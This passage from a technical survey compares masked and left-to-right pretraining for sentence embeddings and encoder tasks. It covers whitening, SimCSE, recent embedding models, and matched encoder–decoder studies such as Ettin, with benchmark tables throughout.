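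In the fourth version, the main network still reads placeholders, but the smaller network discards the vectors computed there and starts again from the stored placeholder vector. The main network is then not directly trained to build predictions at those positions, and most of the gain remains. So most of the damage comes from training the network to build predictions at the placeholders, because those predictions take up directions that words could have used. The presence of an unfamiliar symbol does little damage by itself. MAE-LM closed the gap in effective rank, and its vectors for real words still had a higher effective rank than an ordinary masked model's after fine-tuning on MNLI.

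Word2vec and left-to-right models have no placeholder, so they don't waste dimensions on one. Meng and colleagues point out that any model could similarly waste dimensions on tokens that are common in its pretraining text but rare or absent in later use.

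## Sentence vectors from masked and left-to-right models

Search engines and clustering tools often represent each text by one vector and compare texts by cosine similarity. Masked and left-to-right pretraining both train a network to predict single tokens, not to produce such a vector, so the network can have excellent token vectors and still lack a good vector for the whole text.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, locate the problem in the formula for the predictions. Both kinds of model compute the probability of token $x$ in context $c$ as

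$$p(x\mid c) = \frac{\exp(h_c\cdot w_x)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(h_c\cdot w_{x'})},$$

where $h_c$ is the network's vector for the context and $w_x$ is the output vector of the token. Training therefore adjusts dot products between contexts and words. Comparing two sentences requires a dot product between two contexts, $h_c\cdot h_{c'}$, which never appears in the loss.

Training indirectly affects how similar two context vectors are. If "The bank was ___" and "The slope was ___" both often continue with "steep", both context vectors move towards the vector for "steep", and so towards each other. But contexts that fit the same words can differ in meaning. For example, almost any word that fits "I like this ___" also fits "I dislike this ___".

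### Which words reach the pooled vector

The usual pooling methods are to average the token vectors, to take the vector of BERT's special start token (the CLS vector), or to take the last token's vector. The attention pattern determines which words each of these can draw on:

| Sentence vector | Bidirectional attention | Causal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Start token (CLS) | whole text | only itself, so the same for every text |
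| Last token | whole text | whole text |
| Average | whole text at every position | whole text, but early words reach more of the vectors |

In "The bank was steep and muddy", causal attention lets "bank" affect five of the six token vectors and "muddy" only one.

A vector can draw on the whole text and still describe it poorly. The only task that directly trained BERT's CLS vector was predicting whether one passage followed another. A left-to-right model uses the last token's vector to predict what comes after the text, which is why a prompt asking for a one-word summary helps so much. *Causal2Vec* reports that joining the last token's vector to that of its added summary token worked better than using the last token's vector alone, in models with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

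### Untuned BERT against averaged GloVe

BERT can compare two sentences accurately if it reads both in one input, but this is slow. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) report in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million passes, or 65 hours on one graphics processor. With one vector per sentence, the same search takes about five seconds.

Many people were already using BERT's vectors in this way, so Reimers and Gurevych tested how good they were. They used seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarities, multiplied by 100. In a second test, they trained a simple classifier on the frozen vectors for seven tasks, such as judging film reviews:

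| Sentence vector | Similarity | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average | 61.3 | 81.5 |
| BERT, average | 54.8 | 84.9 |
| BERT, CLS vector | 29.2 | 84.7 |

BERT did worse than GloVe on similarity, even though GloVe's static vectors ignore context, but BERT did better on classification. Reimers and Gurevych explain that cosine similarity treats every number in a vector equally, while a classifier can learn which ones matter. BERT's vectors thus contained plenty of information about the sentences, but in a form that cosine similarity couldn't use well.

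The similarity result understated BERT's performance because the last layer is a poor choice. Li and colleagues raised the average score from 56.2 to 63.7, above GloVe's, by averaging the last two layers. In *WhiteningBERT*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) got 56.0 from the last layer and 62.2 from the first.

Results also depend on the scoring method. *SBERT-WK* (2020) reports 61.5 for averaged BERT and 59.3 for averaged GloVe. On one of the datasets, GloVe scored 70.7 in Reimers and Gurevych's tests but 50.5 in *SBERT-WK*. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) lists several ways in which published evaluations differ, including the correlation measure and how results are combined. So it is unclear whether averaged BERT is slightly better or slightly worse than averaged GloVe. The CLS vector, however, was far behind in all these comparisons.

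### Rescaling the space

Li and colleagues blamed anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions, and traced part of it to word frequency. BERT's stored vectors for the 100 most common words had an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for the rarest group they measured. Rare words were also further from their nearest neighbours. The measured similarity between two sentences could therefore reflect how common their words are as well as what the sentences mean.

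Their remedy, BERT-flow, trains a small invertible network to turn BERT's sentence vectors into vectors that follow a standard normal distribution, which spreads them evenly in all directions. BERT itself doesn't change, and the mapping loses no information because it is invertible. The average score rose from 63.7 to 69.6 when they fitted the mapping to sentences from the test datasets, without using the ratings. It rose only to 65.4 when they fitted the mapping to sentences from elsewhere.

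BERT-flow also made the vectors less sensitive to wording. Untuned BERT tends to give similar vectors to sentences that differ by only a few edits, such as "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant". Its similarity scores had a correlation of −0.50 with the number of edits, compared with −0.25 for human ratings and −0.28 for BERT-flow.

Whitening is a simpler correction. If the rows of $E$ are sentence vectors and $m$ is their mean, the corrected vectors are

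$$\hat E = (E-m)\,U D^{-1/2},$$

where the columns of $U$ are the directions in which the centred vectors vary independently, and $D$ contains the amount of variation in each. The result varies equally in every direction. Subtracting the mean also removes any number that is large in every vector, such as the constant 30 in the earlier example.

Huang and colleagues found that whitening raised BERT's average score from 63.0 to 67.8. It added only 0.1 points for LaBSE, an encoder already trained to match sentences with their translations. On one of the seven datasets, whitening lowered the scores of all four models they tested.

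*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) advises against whitening for classification, where a trained classifier can already learn its own weights. It also conjectures that whitening helps with similarity only before fine-tuning. But Gao and colleagues report that whitening raised the score of a fine-tuned model, Sentence-BERT, from 74.9 to 77.0.

### Training on whole sentences

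Reimers and Gurevych's own solution, Sentence-BERT, was to fine-tune BERT on about a million sentence pairs, each labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. BERT processes the two sentences separately, and its token vectors for each are averaged to give $u$ and $v$. A classifier then predicts the label from $u$, $v$ and the absolute differences $|u-v|$. Fine-tuning takes less than 20 minutes. Removing $|u-v|$ lowered the similarity score on development data from 80.8 to 66.0, so comparing the two vectors directly during training matters a great deal.

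SimCSE trains without labels in the same way as LLM2Vec's contrastive step: two passes over a sentence, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, give slightly different vectors $h_i$ and $h_i^+$. For a batch of $N$ sentences, the loss for sentence $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(h_i,h_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(h_i,h_j^+)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs. Unlike pretraining, this loss directly trains the quantity that users later compute.

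A second version uses labelled pairs. It moves each sentence towards one that follows from it and away from one that contradicts it. Gao and colleagues compared the methods on the same seven datasets, all starting from the 12-layer BERT except GloVe:

| Method | Labelled pairs? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average | no | 61.3 |
| BERT, average of first and last layers | no | 56.7 |
| BERT with whitening | no | 66.3 |
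| BERT-flow | no | 66.6 |
| SimCSE | no | 76.3 |
| Sentence-BERT | yes | 74.9 |
| SimCSE | yes | 81.6 |

The unlabelled version of SimCSE used one million sentences from Wikipedia, far too few to account for BERT's knowledge of language. The method's success depends on the small random difference between the two copies of each sentence. On development data, it scored 82.5 when parts of the network were switched off at random in each pass, but only 43.6 when the same parts were off in both. Deleting a random word to create the second copy gave 75.9.

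Gao and colleagues explain the gains with two measures. Alignment is how close the vectors of matching sentences are, and uniformity is how evenly all sentence vectors spread out. Untuned BERT has good alignment but poor uniformity. Whitening and BERT-flow improve uniformity but worsen alignment, while SimCSE improves uniformity and keeps alignment good.

Once training targets the sentence vector, the choice of pooling matters much less. When trained on labelled pairs, SimCSE scored 86.2 on development data using the CLS vector and 86.1 using an average. The CLS vector's earlier low score was therefore due to how it had been trained, not to its position.

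These results count against the claim that two-sided context alone produces better sentence vectors. BERT combines left and right context in every layer, yet its untuned average was roughly level with GloVe's. SimCSE then added about 20 points without changing the attention pattern. Models with causal attention can also produce good sentence vectors. LLaMA-2-7B scored 74.9 on these seven datasets with only a prompt for a one-word summary, and Lin and colleagues reached 79.9 by combining a better prompt with reversed text. But LLaMA-2-7B has over 60 times as many parameters as the 12-layer BERT, so we can't use this comparison to judge which attention pattern is better. Two-sided pretraining could still help when both kinds of model get the same sentence-level training.

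### The November 2026 study

Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong*, tested this possibility. Sentence vectors from adapted left-to-right models often score very well, but these models are usually larger than masked models and have trained on far more text. To separate these factors, Okada and colleagues compared three kinds of model, each with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and in Japanese and English, which makes twelve models:

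- a masked encoder trained from scratch, based on the ModernBERT design;
- a left-to-right decoder trained from scratch, based on the Llama design;
- Sarashina2.2, an existing left-to-right decoder that had already trained on about 10 trillion tokens of Japanese and English.

The encoders and decoders trained from scratch used the same text, about 10 billion tokens for the smaller models and 20 billion for the larger ones. All the models then had the same contrastive training, first on more than 40 million loosely matched pairs, such as titles and articles, and then on about a million labelled examples or fewer. Okada and colleagues removed the causal mask from the decoders before this stage, and averaged the token vectors in every model. The scores are averages over five types of task, including search, sentence similarity and clustering:

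| Language and size | Encoder from scratch | Decoder from scratch | Decoder with 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 0.5 billion | 62.1 | 57.1 | 62.8 |
| Japanese, 1 billion | 63.5 | 61.5 | 66.4 |
| English, 0.5 billion | 53.7 | 52.1 | 56.5 |
| English, 1 billion | 54.8 | 52.9 | 57.6 |

With equal pretraining text, the encoder scored 1.5 to 4.9 points higher than the decoder, even though masked training gives a model fewer predictions to learn from per passage. The decoder still trailed after it was given access to later words and trained with that access on tens of millions of pairs, which suggests that left-to-right models lack more than access to later words. Two other decoder designs, based on Mistral and Qwen2.5, also scored below the encoder in English, by 1.0 and 1.9 points.

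Extensive pretraining added 4.4 to 5.7 points to the decoder's score, enough to overtake the encoder in all four settings. Both decoders had the same size and used bidirectional attention for their sentence vectors, so neither size nor attention can explain the gain. The amount of text doesn't fully explain it either, because InstructLM-500M, trained on about 100 billion tokens, scored about as well after adaptation as Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on 18 trillion. Okada and colleagues suggest that the quality and mix of the text also matter.

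Some individual tasks were exceptions. In Japanese search, the smaller encoder scored 61.1 and the extensively pretrained decoder 55.5, even though the decoder was trained on a thousand times as much text. On Japanese clustering, the larger decoder trained from scratch did better than the two models it was compared with.

### What the diagnostics explain

To find out which abilities go with good sentence vectors, Okada and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models on language tasks before any embedding training. These are the results for the smaller models:

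| Test | Language | Encoder from scratch | Decoder from scratch | Decoder with 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | English | 82.5 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence similarity | Japanese | 84.6 | 77.4 | 88.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | English | 80.2 | 73.0 | 84.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Japanese | 86.6 | 78.4 | 91.0 |
| Commonsense questions | English | 40.7 | 27.7 | 66.6 |
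| Commonsense questions | Japanese | 79.5 | 62.3 | 91.7 |
| Finding answers in a passage | English | 85.5 | 63.9 | 87.5 |
| Finding answers in a passage | Japanese | 74.6 | 55.7 | 73.0 |

The models ranked in the same order on similarity, inference and commonsense tasks as on sentence vectors, in both languages and at both sizes. The encoder came first at finding answers in Japanese. Okada and colleagues conclude that understanding whole sentences matters more for sentence vectors than finding answers does.

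That conclusion is shaky because the decoders kept their causal mask in these tests. BERT's ablation on SQuAD showed that the mask makes it hard to recognise where an answer starts, so the different ranking in Japanese may reflect the mask rather than a weaker link between the two abilities.

Alignment and uniformity (how evenly the vectors are spread) didn't predict the rankings. Among the smaller models, the decoder trained from scratch had the best alignment after embedding training but the lowest scores. Vectors from the models trained from scratch also became less evenly spread during embedding training, whereas SimCSE's became more evenly spread.

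Okada and colleagues also measured the share of attention that went to later tokens, which would be 0.5 if attention were uniform. In the larger, extensively pretrained English decoder, the correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.39 to 0.84 in the first 100 training steps. The share of attention on later tokens was still 0.39 by then and reached 0.62 only after 3,000 steps. Most of the improvement therefore came before attention had finished shifting toward later tokens.

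The decoder trained from scratch ended with a share of 0.45, almost the same as the encoder's 0.44, but its vectors were worse. It evidently attended to later words about as much as the encoder did, so the difference must come from how the network used those words or from what it had learned before. Okada and colleagues think removing the mask may not fully undo the effects of left-to-right pretraining.

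Pooling can't explain the difference, because all the models used averaging during training. Switching to last-token pooling after training lowered the larger English models' scores by 23 to 26 points, with the largest drop for the encoder. This shows how much a trained model depends on the pooling method it trained with, but not that averaging is better, because none of the models trained with last-token pooling.

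The encoder and decoders differ in design as well as in objective. For example, most of the encoder's layers attend only to nearby tokens. Okada and colleagues tried three decoder designs but only one encoder design, so they can't attribute the whole gap to masking.

The amount of pretraining text was also small by current standards. For the smaller English models, the encoder's lead shrank from 2.1 points a quarter of the way through the main pretraining stage to 1.5 at the end. The lead might disappear with trillions of tokens, but no encoder in the study had that much pretraining. No model had more than 1 billion parameters, while many leading embedding models have several billion.

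### Leading embedding models at the end of 2026

An embedding model is one that developers have trained specifically to produce vectors for texts. Hugging Face's *Bekko Embedding* (2026) describes a newer class with several billion parameters, built on large language models, and recommends it to anyone with the hardware to run it. Its examples include Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Nemotron-3-Embed-8B. Most of the prominent models with a known design started as left-to-right models, but they differ in whether they kept the causal mask:

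| Model | Starting point | Attention | Sentence vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen3 | causal | last token |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | Llama-3.1-8B | bidirectional | average |
| Giga-Embeddings, 0.5 to 10 billion parameters | left-to-right models | bidirectional | average |
| EmbeddingGemma 2, 0.7 billion parameters | Gemma 4 | bidirectional | average |

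*Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes a model that adds an end-of-text token to the input and uses that token's final-layer vector. llama-embed-nemotron-8b ranked first on a multilingual leaderboard in October 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama‑Embed‑Nemotron‑8B Text Embedding Model Ranks First on Multilingual MTEB Leaderboard* (2025). *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which covers NVIDIA models for searching document images, describes removing the causal mask as common practice and reports a substantial improvement from doing so. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) follows LLM2Vec in removing the mask.

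EmbeddingGemma 2, which Google released in October 2026, handles images, audio and video as well as text. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) removed the mask without a separate stage of masked training, which they consider unnecessary. They suggest that the first stage of embedding training, on about 300 billion tokens of text, gives the model time to adjust. They also cite Gemini Embedding 2, Google's larger commercial model, as an example of the switch to bidirectional attention. According to *WeMM-Embedding* (2026), Google hasn't disclosed that model's size.

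Qwen3 Embedding uses a causal mask and is still competitive. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) compared models on 37 tasks. The largest Qwen3 Embedding model scored 77.0, just behind the best embedding model, Octen-8B, at 77.2, while a Nemotron model of the same size scored 75.3. These scores don't show that causal attention is better, because the models also differ in their starting points and training data.

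Size alone can make a larger difference. In the same comparison, Qwen3 Embedding scored 72.5 with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.9 with 4 billion and 77.0 with 8 billion, all with causal attention. The 4.5-point gap between the smallest and largest versions is more than twice the gap between the largest version and the Nemotron model.

The amount and method of embedding training also vary. EmbeddingGemma 2 processed about 2.9 trillion tokens in its embedding training, 290 times as many as Okada and colleagues' smaller models used in pretraining. Vera and colleagues trained it partly to copy the vectors of Gemini Embedding 2. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) similarly learned from Qwen3-Embedding-4B. A small model's rank can therefore reflect the quality of the larger model it copied.

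Rankings also depend on the mix of tasks. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, SFR-2 has the highest score of the listed embedding models on classification and clustering, but the lowest on sentence similarity. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) reports that a Granite model with 311 million parameters beats EmbeddingGemma 2 at text search in English and across languages, though the Granite model handles only text. *MMTEB*, the benchmark behind the multilingual leaderboard, spans more than 500 tasks, so its rankings depend less on any single one. But a broader benchmark still can't separate the effect of the pretraining objective from the effects of model size and data. All four models in the table of current models began with left-to-right pretraining, so their ranks can't show how a masked model with the same size, data and embedding training would have done.

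## Models trained on the same data with different objectives

BERT's ablation compared a masked and a left-to-right model trained on the same text, but at only one size and with the methods of 2018. Most later comparisons put a small encoder against a much larger decoder trained on far more text. Two recent studies again compared matched models, using current designs. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoders and decoders, called Ettin, on up to 2 trillion tokens. In both studies, masked training gave better results on most tasks that depend on a model's vectors. The studies reached different conclusions about whether further training can turn a left-to-right model into an equally good encoder.

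### Attention and objective as separate choices

Masked and left-to-right models differ in both their attention pattern and which tokens they predict, so comparing them changes both at once. Artetxe and colleagues tried to vary the two separately in 2022. They hid some tokens and moved the placeholders to the end of the input, where each kept its original position number. With "bank" hidden, the example sentence becomes "The was steep and muddy ___", and the placeholder is still marked as position 2. Under causal attention, the placeholder can attend to all the visible words, so the model predicts "bank" from the words on both sides of its original position. The vector at "was" still reflects only "The" and "was". Letting the visible words attend to each other in both directions changes their vectors without changing what the model has to predict.

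Artetxe and colleagues found that, in models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, bidirectional attention helped with fine-tuning and filling gaps but hurt next-token prediction and tasks performed from a prompt alone. This suggests that bidirectional attention among the visible words has a benefit beyond giving predictions context from both sides.

*DecBERT* (2022) adds causal masks to BERT and reports that they are effective on GLUE, which suggests that the best attention pattern need not be bidirectional everywhere. The reasoning is that causal attention is sensitive to word order by itself, because each token attends to a different number of predecessors, whereas bidirectional attention gets information about order only from the position vectors.

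### The comparison at 100 billion tokens

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues changed the attention and the objective together, as most people do in practice. They trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens of English web text, in the same order. The masked models came in four versions, with 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the tokens hidden. They then fine-tuned every model on 12 datasets, with six learning rates and five random seeds each.

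The table shows the models with 610 million parameters, with 40% of the tokens hidden for the masked one:

| Task | Masked | Left-to-right |
|---|---|---|
| **Classification, average** | 87.0 | 83.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 87.0 | 84.1 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 82.6 | 75.5 |
| **Entity tagging, average** | 92.2 | 92.7 |
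| **Question answering, average** | 62.8 | 42.1 |
| SQuAD | 77.8 | 69.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.6 | 56.4 |
| ReCoRD | 39.9 | 0.4 |
| **Retrieval, average** | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| Natural Questions | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| MS MARCO | 91.7 | 89.9 |
| MLDR (long documents) | 60.3 | 53.2 |

The average gap of 20.7 points in question answering is misleading because one task, ReCoRD, inflates it. Without ReCoRD, the average gap is 11.3 points. In ReCoRD, the model has to find the name that completes a statement about a news passage. The left-to-right model scored 0.4, which means that it never learned the task, and the masked model's score has a margin of error of 5.3 points.

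SQuAD 2.0 scores are also hard to interpret, because a model can score about 50 by calling every question unanswerable. An early checkpoint of the masked model presumably did this, scoring 50.1 on SQuAD 2.0 but 0.0 on the original SQuAD. The left-to-right model scored 56.4 on SQuAD 2.0, only about six points higher. The 8.3-point gap on the original SQuAD is the most informative of the three.

The averages for the other tasks also combine very different results. The two models scored almost the same on SST-2, but the masked model led by 7.1 points on MNLI, which requires comparing two sentences. About 70% of the total retrieval gap comes from MLDR, the only one of the three retrieval sets made up of long documents.

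In entity tagging (finding and classifying names), the left-to-right model's small lead depends on the masking rate. The masked model scored 92.8 when only 20% of its tokens had been hidden, compared with 92.7 for the left-to-right model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that entity tagging may depend less than other tasks on context from both sides, but they did not test this.

### What the bidirectional fine-tuning measured

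Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with bidirectional attention. This gave the left-to-right models access to later words, which they had never had in pretraining. They had at most 1,000 updates of 32 examples each to adjust, which covers less than a tenth of MNLI's training set. The scores therefore reflect both what a model learned in pretraining and how quickly it adapts to the new attention pattern.

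The results on MNLI suggest that adapting was a real problem:

| Parameters | Masked | Left-to-right |
|---|---|---|
| 210 million | 78.7 | 74.6 |
| 610 million | 82.6 | 75.5 |
| 1 billion | 84.4 | 71.9 |

The largest left-to-right model did worst, probably because the change of mask hurt its performance more than that of the smallest. It is unlikely to have learned less about language than the smallest model had.

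After further masked training on only 5 billion tokens, the left-to-right model with 610 million parameters improved from 53.2 to 60.5 on MLDR, level with the masked model. So the gap on long documents seems to have come mostly from the unfamiliar mask. The same training closed about half of the gap on SQuAD, raising the score from 69.4 to 73.5, and somewhat less than half on MNLI, raising it from 75.5 to 78.2.

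Left-to-right pretraining did have one advantage in fine-tuning, because the results varied less with the choice of learning rate. This helps anyone who can't test several rates.

### The Ettin pairs

Weller and colleagues trained an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, using ModernBERT's recipe and the same public data for both. They trained most of the models on 2 trillion tokens and the largest pair on about a third of that. For the encoders, they masked 30% of the tokens for most of the training and 15% in the last phase.

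Both kinds of model were competitive with existing models of their type. The encoder with 150 million parameters averaged 88.9 on GLUE, compared with 88.4 for ModernBERT, and the largest decoder averaged 59.0 on a set of generative tasks, compared with 56.6 for Llama 3.2 1B. The training recipe, though built for encoders, therefore did not produce poor decoders.

The team then switched the objectives and trained most of the models on another 50 billion tokens, and the largest pair on about a third as many. They turned the decoders into encoders with masked next-token prediction, and the encoders into decoders with ordinary left-to-right training. The retrieval scores in the table are for search on MS MARCO. They are much lower than those of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who searched only a small set of labelled documents.

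| Parameters | Test | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder turned encoder | Encoder turned decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | MNLI | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400 million | MNLI | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1 billion | MNLI | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| 150 million | retrieval | 40.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 37.6 |
| 400 million | retrieval | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 39.7 |
| 1 billion | retrieval | 43.4 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 40.8 |

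The encoder beat the decoder at every size on both tests. The 400-million-parameter encoder also beat the 1-billion-parameter decoder on both, though that decoder was trained on only a third as much text.

How much we can conclude from this about later words depends on which mask the decoders had during fine-tuning, which Weller and colleagues don't specify. According to JHU-CLSP's *Ettin*, the project's code page, users should load each converted model as the type it was converted to. Hugging Face's *ModernBERT Decoder* documents a ready-made classifier that uses the original decoders as decoders. So the original decoders probably kept their causal mask, and the decoders converted to encoders probably had bidirectional attention.

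If so, the two studies put left-to-right models at different disadvantages. The Ettin decoders kept the attention mask they were pretrained with and could not use later words, while those of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues could use later words, but through a mask they were not pretrained with. The masked models led on MNLI in both studies, by 3.1 points at 400 million parameters in Ettin and by 7.1 points at 610 million in the other, so neither disadvantage alone can explain both results.

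The models in the last two columns of the table had both kinds of training, in opposite orders. On MNLI, the encoder turned decoder did better than the decoder turned encoder at all six sizes, even though it probably had to work with causal attention, so the objective of the first 2 trillion tokens mattered more. On retrieval, the decoder turned encoder did better at all six sizes, so the final attention pattern mattered more. The view that left-to-right models lack only access to later words therefore fits the retrieval results quite well but the MNLI results badly.

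The difference may arise partly because a decoder's last token already has access to both sentences of an MNLI pair, so providing later words changes little.

Hugging Face's blog post *Ettin Suite* (2025) concludes from the failed conversions that architecture matters fundamentally, not just the training objective. This is hard to accept, because a converted decoder has the same layers and probably the same attention as an encoder, so whatever it still lacks must come from how it was trained.

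The difference is larger on a pronoun test that involves no fine-tuning. The model has to pick which of two people a pronoun refers to, so guessing scores 50%. At 400 million parameters, the encoder got 70.3% right, the decoder 55.3%, the decoder turned encoder 55.1% and the encoder turned decoder 54.0%. Surprisingly, a short period of left-to-right training lowered the encoder's score by 16 points. Part of the difference may come from how the test scores each type of model's predictions. At smaller sizes, all four models scored close to 50%.

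### Predictions per token

In a passage of 2,048 tokens, a left-to-right model makes 2,047 predictions. A masked model, which predicts only the hidden tokens, makes about 1,020 at a masking rate of 50%, 820 at 40% and 310 at 15%. Each pass takes about the same amount of compute, because the network processes the whole passage in every case.

This gives left-to-right models an early lead, which shows in the checkpoints that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues saved during training. The models have 610 million parameters, and the masked ones had 40% of their tokens hidden:

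| Model | Tokens read | Tokens predicted | Classification | Entity tagging | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 4.7 billion | 4.7 billion | 73.6 | 89.5 | 26.9 | 47.8 |
| Masked | 4.7 billion | 1.9 billion | 68.2 | 86.8 | 17.0 | 30.6 |
| Masked | 11.8 billion | 4.7 billion | 72.5 | 89.4 | 27.9 | 54.5 |

After reading the same amount of text, the left-to-right model was well ahead on all four tasks. Once the masked model had made as many predictions as the left-to-right model, it was about level on three tasks and ahead on retrieval. At this stage, a model seems to learn about as much from a masked prediction as from a left-to-right one, and masked training is slow mainly because it makes fewer predictions from the same text. The masked model in the last row had also read 2.5 times as much text, so the comparison slightly favors it.

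The left-to-right model lost its lead as training continued. By about 24 billion tokens, the masked model had overtaken it in classification, and by about 47 billion the masked model was slightly ahead in retrieval. Over the next 47 billion tokens, the masked model gained 9.5 points in question answering and 3.1 in retrieval, while the left-to-right model gained 1.2 and 0.5. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues describe the left-to-right model as saturating earlier. The unfamiliar attention mask in fine-tuning may also have held down the left-to-right model's scores, even if it was still learning.

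### Choosing the masking rate

The best masking rate depended on the task and the size of the model:

| Task | Parameters | 20% hidden | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 210 million | 51.7 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 48.7 |
| Question answering | 610 million | 65.0 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| Question answering | 1 billion | 68.4 | 62.0 | 70.3 | 69.6 |
| Retrieval | 210 million | 74.7 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
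| Retrieval | 610 million | 77.0 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Retrieval | 1 billion | 79.2 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 82.0 |

Retrieval improved with more masking at every model size. This may be because, with half the words missing, the nearest words are less often enough to fill a gap, so the model has to learn to use more distant ones. For question answering, the smallest model did best with 20% of words masked and the largest with 40%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues note that Wettig and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models tend to benefit from higher masking rates.

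The two larger models do worse at 30% than at both 20% and 40%, and it is difficult to see why. At 1 billion parameters, the question answering score fell from 68.4 at 20% to 62.0 at 30%, then rose to 70.3 at 40%. Each figure comes from a single pretraining run, and the repeated fine-tuning can't average out an unlucky one. Differences of a point or two between rates are therefore weak evidence, though the steady trend in retrieval is more convincing.

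None of the models used BERT's 15% masking rate throughout pretraining. In classification and entity tagging, scores at the four masking rates differed by at most 1.2 points at any model size, so the choice of a rate between 20% and 50% makes little difference for these tasks.

### Left-to-right training before masked training

Since left-to-right models learn faster at first and masked models end up better, it makes sense to try one after the other. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens between the two objectives, again with 610 million parameters and 40% masking:

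| Share of left-to-right training | Classification | Entity tagging | SQuAD | SQuAD 2.0 | ReCoRD | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 92.2 | 77.8 | 70.6 | 39.9 | 79.6 |
| About 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 79.2 | 72.3 | 51.8 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 33.6 | 79.7 |
| About 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 76.5 | 64.5 | 43.2 | 79.8 |
| All | 83.6 | 92.7 | 69.4 | 56.4 | 0.4 | 76.2 |

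Training left-to-right for the first quarter and then with masking beat masked training alone in every column. The gains were 0.3 to 1.7 points, except on ReCoRD. They are even smaller when the masked model uses the best masking rate for each task. At a 20% masking rate, for example, masked training alone scored 87.6 in classification and 92.8 in entity tagging. Larger shares of left-to-right training lowered the scores on both versions of SQuAD, so a model seems to need mostly masked training to find answers in a passage.

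The mixed models were also less sensitive to the masking rate. However, the models in that test were trained left-to-right for 95% of the budget, so the masking rate had little time to affect them.

The team then considered someone who already has a finished model and some computing power left. They took a masked and a left-to-right model, each trained on 100 billion tokens, and gave both the same additional masked training. In each cell, the first score is for the model that began with masked training and the second for the one that began left-to-right:

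| Additional masked training | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 / 75.5 | 70.6 / 56.4 | 79.6 / 76.2 |
| 5 billion tokens | 82.9 / 78.2 | 71.1 / 59.1 | 80.4 / 78.6 |
| 28 billion tokens | 83.2 / 83.1 | 72.4 / 65.6 | 79.9 / 80.3 |
| 52 billion tokens | 83.3 / 84.0 | 72.8 / 69.7 | 80.5 / 80.7 |

After 52 billion tokens, the converted model led by 0.7 points on MNLI and by 0.9 points in classification overall (88.4 against 87.5). Its lead in retrieval was too small to mean much, and it was still 3.1 points behind on SQuAD 2.0. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that converting an existing decoder is currently the best way to get a strong encoder.

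### Why the two studies disagree about conversion

Weller and colleagues concluded the opposite, that a converted decoder falls short of an encoder trained as one from the start. Most of their converted models had a similar amount of additional training, but almost everything else was different:

| | Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Weller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right training first | 100 billion tokens | up to 2 trillion tokens |
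| Conversion | 52 billion tokens | up to 50 billion tokens |
| Conversion as share of the total | 34% | 2.4% |
| Objective in conversion | ordinary masked prediction | masked next-token prediction |
| Masking rate in conversion | 40% | 15% |
| Tokens predicted in conversion | about 21 billion | up to about 7.5 billion |
| Compared with | masked model with the same additional training | encoder without additional training |
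| Tests after conversion | 12 datasets | MNLI, MS MARCO and generative tasks |

The results hardly conflict on retrieval. Conversion closed about two thirds of the gap between the Ettin decoder and encoder at 400 million parameters and over 90% of it at 1 billion. At 17 million parameters, the converted model scored slightly higher than the encoder. The results conflict mainly on MNLI, where conversion changed the Ettin decoders' scores by at most one point at every size.

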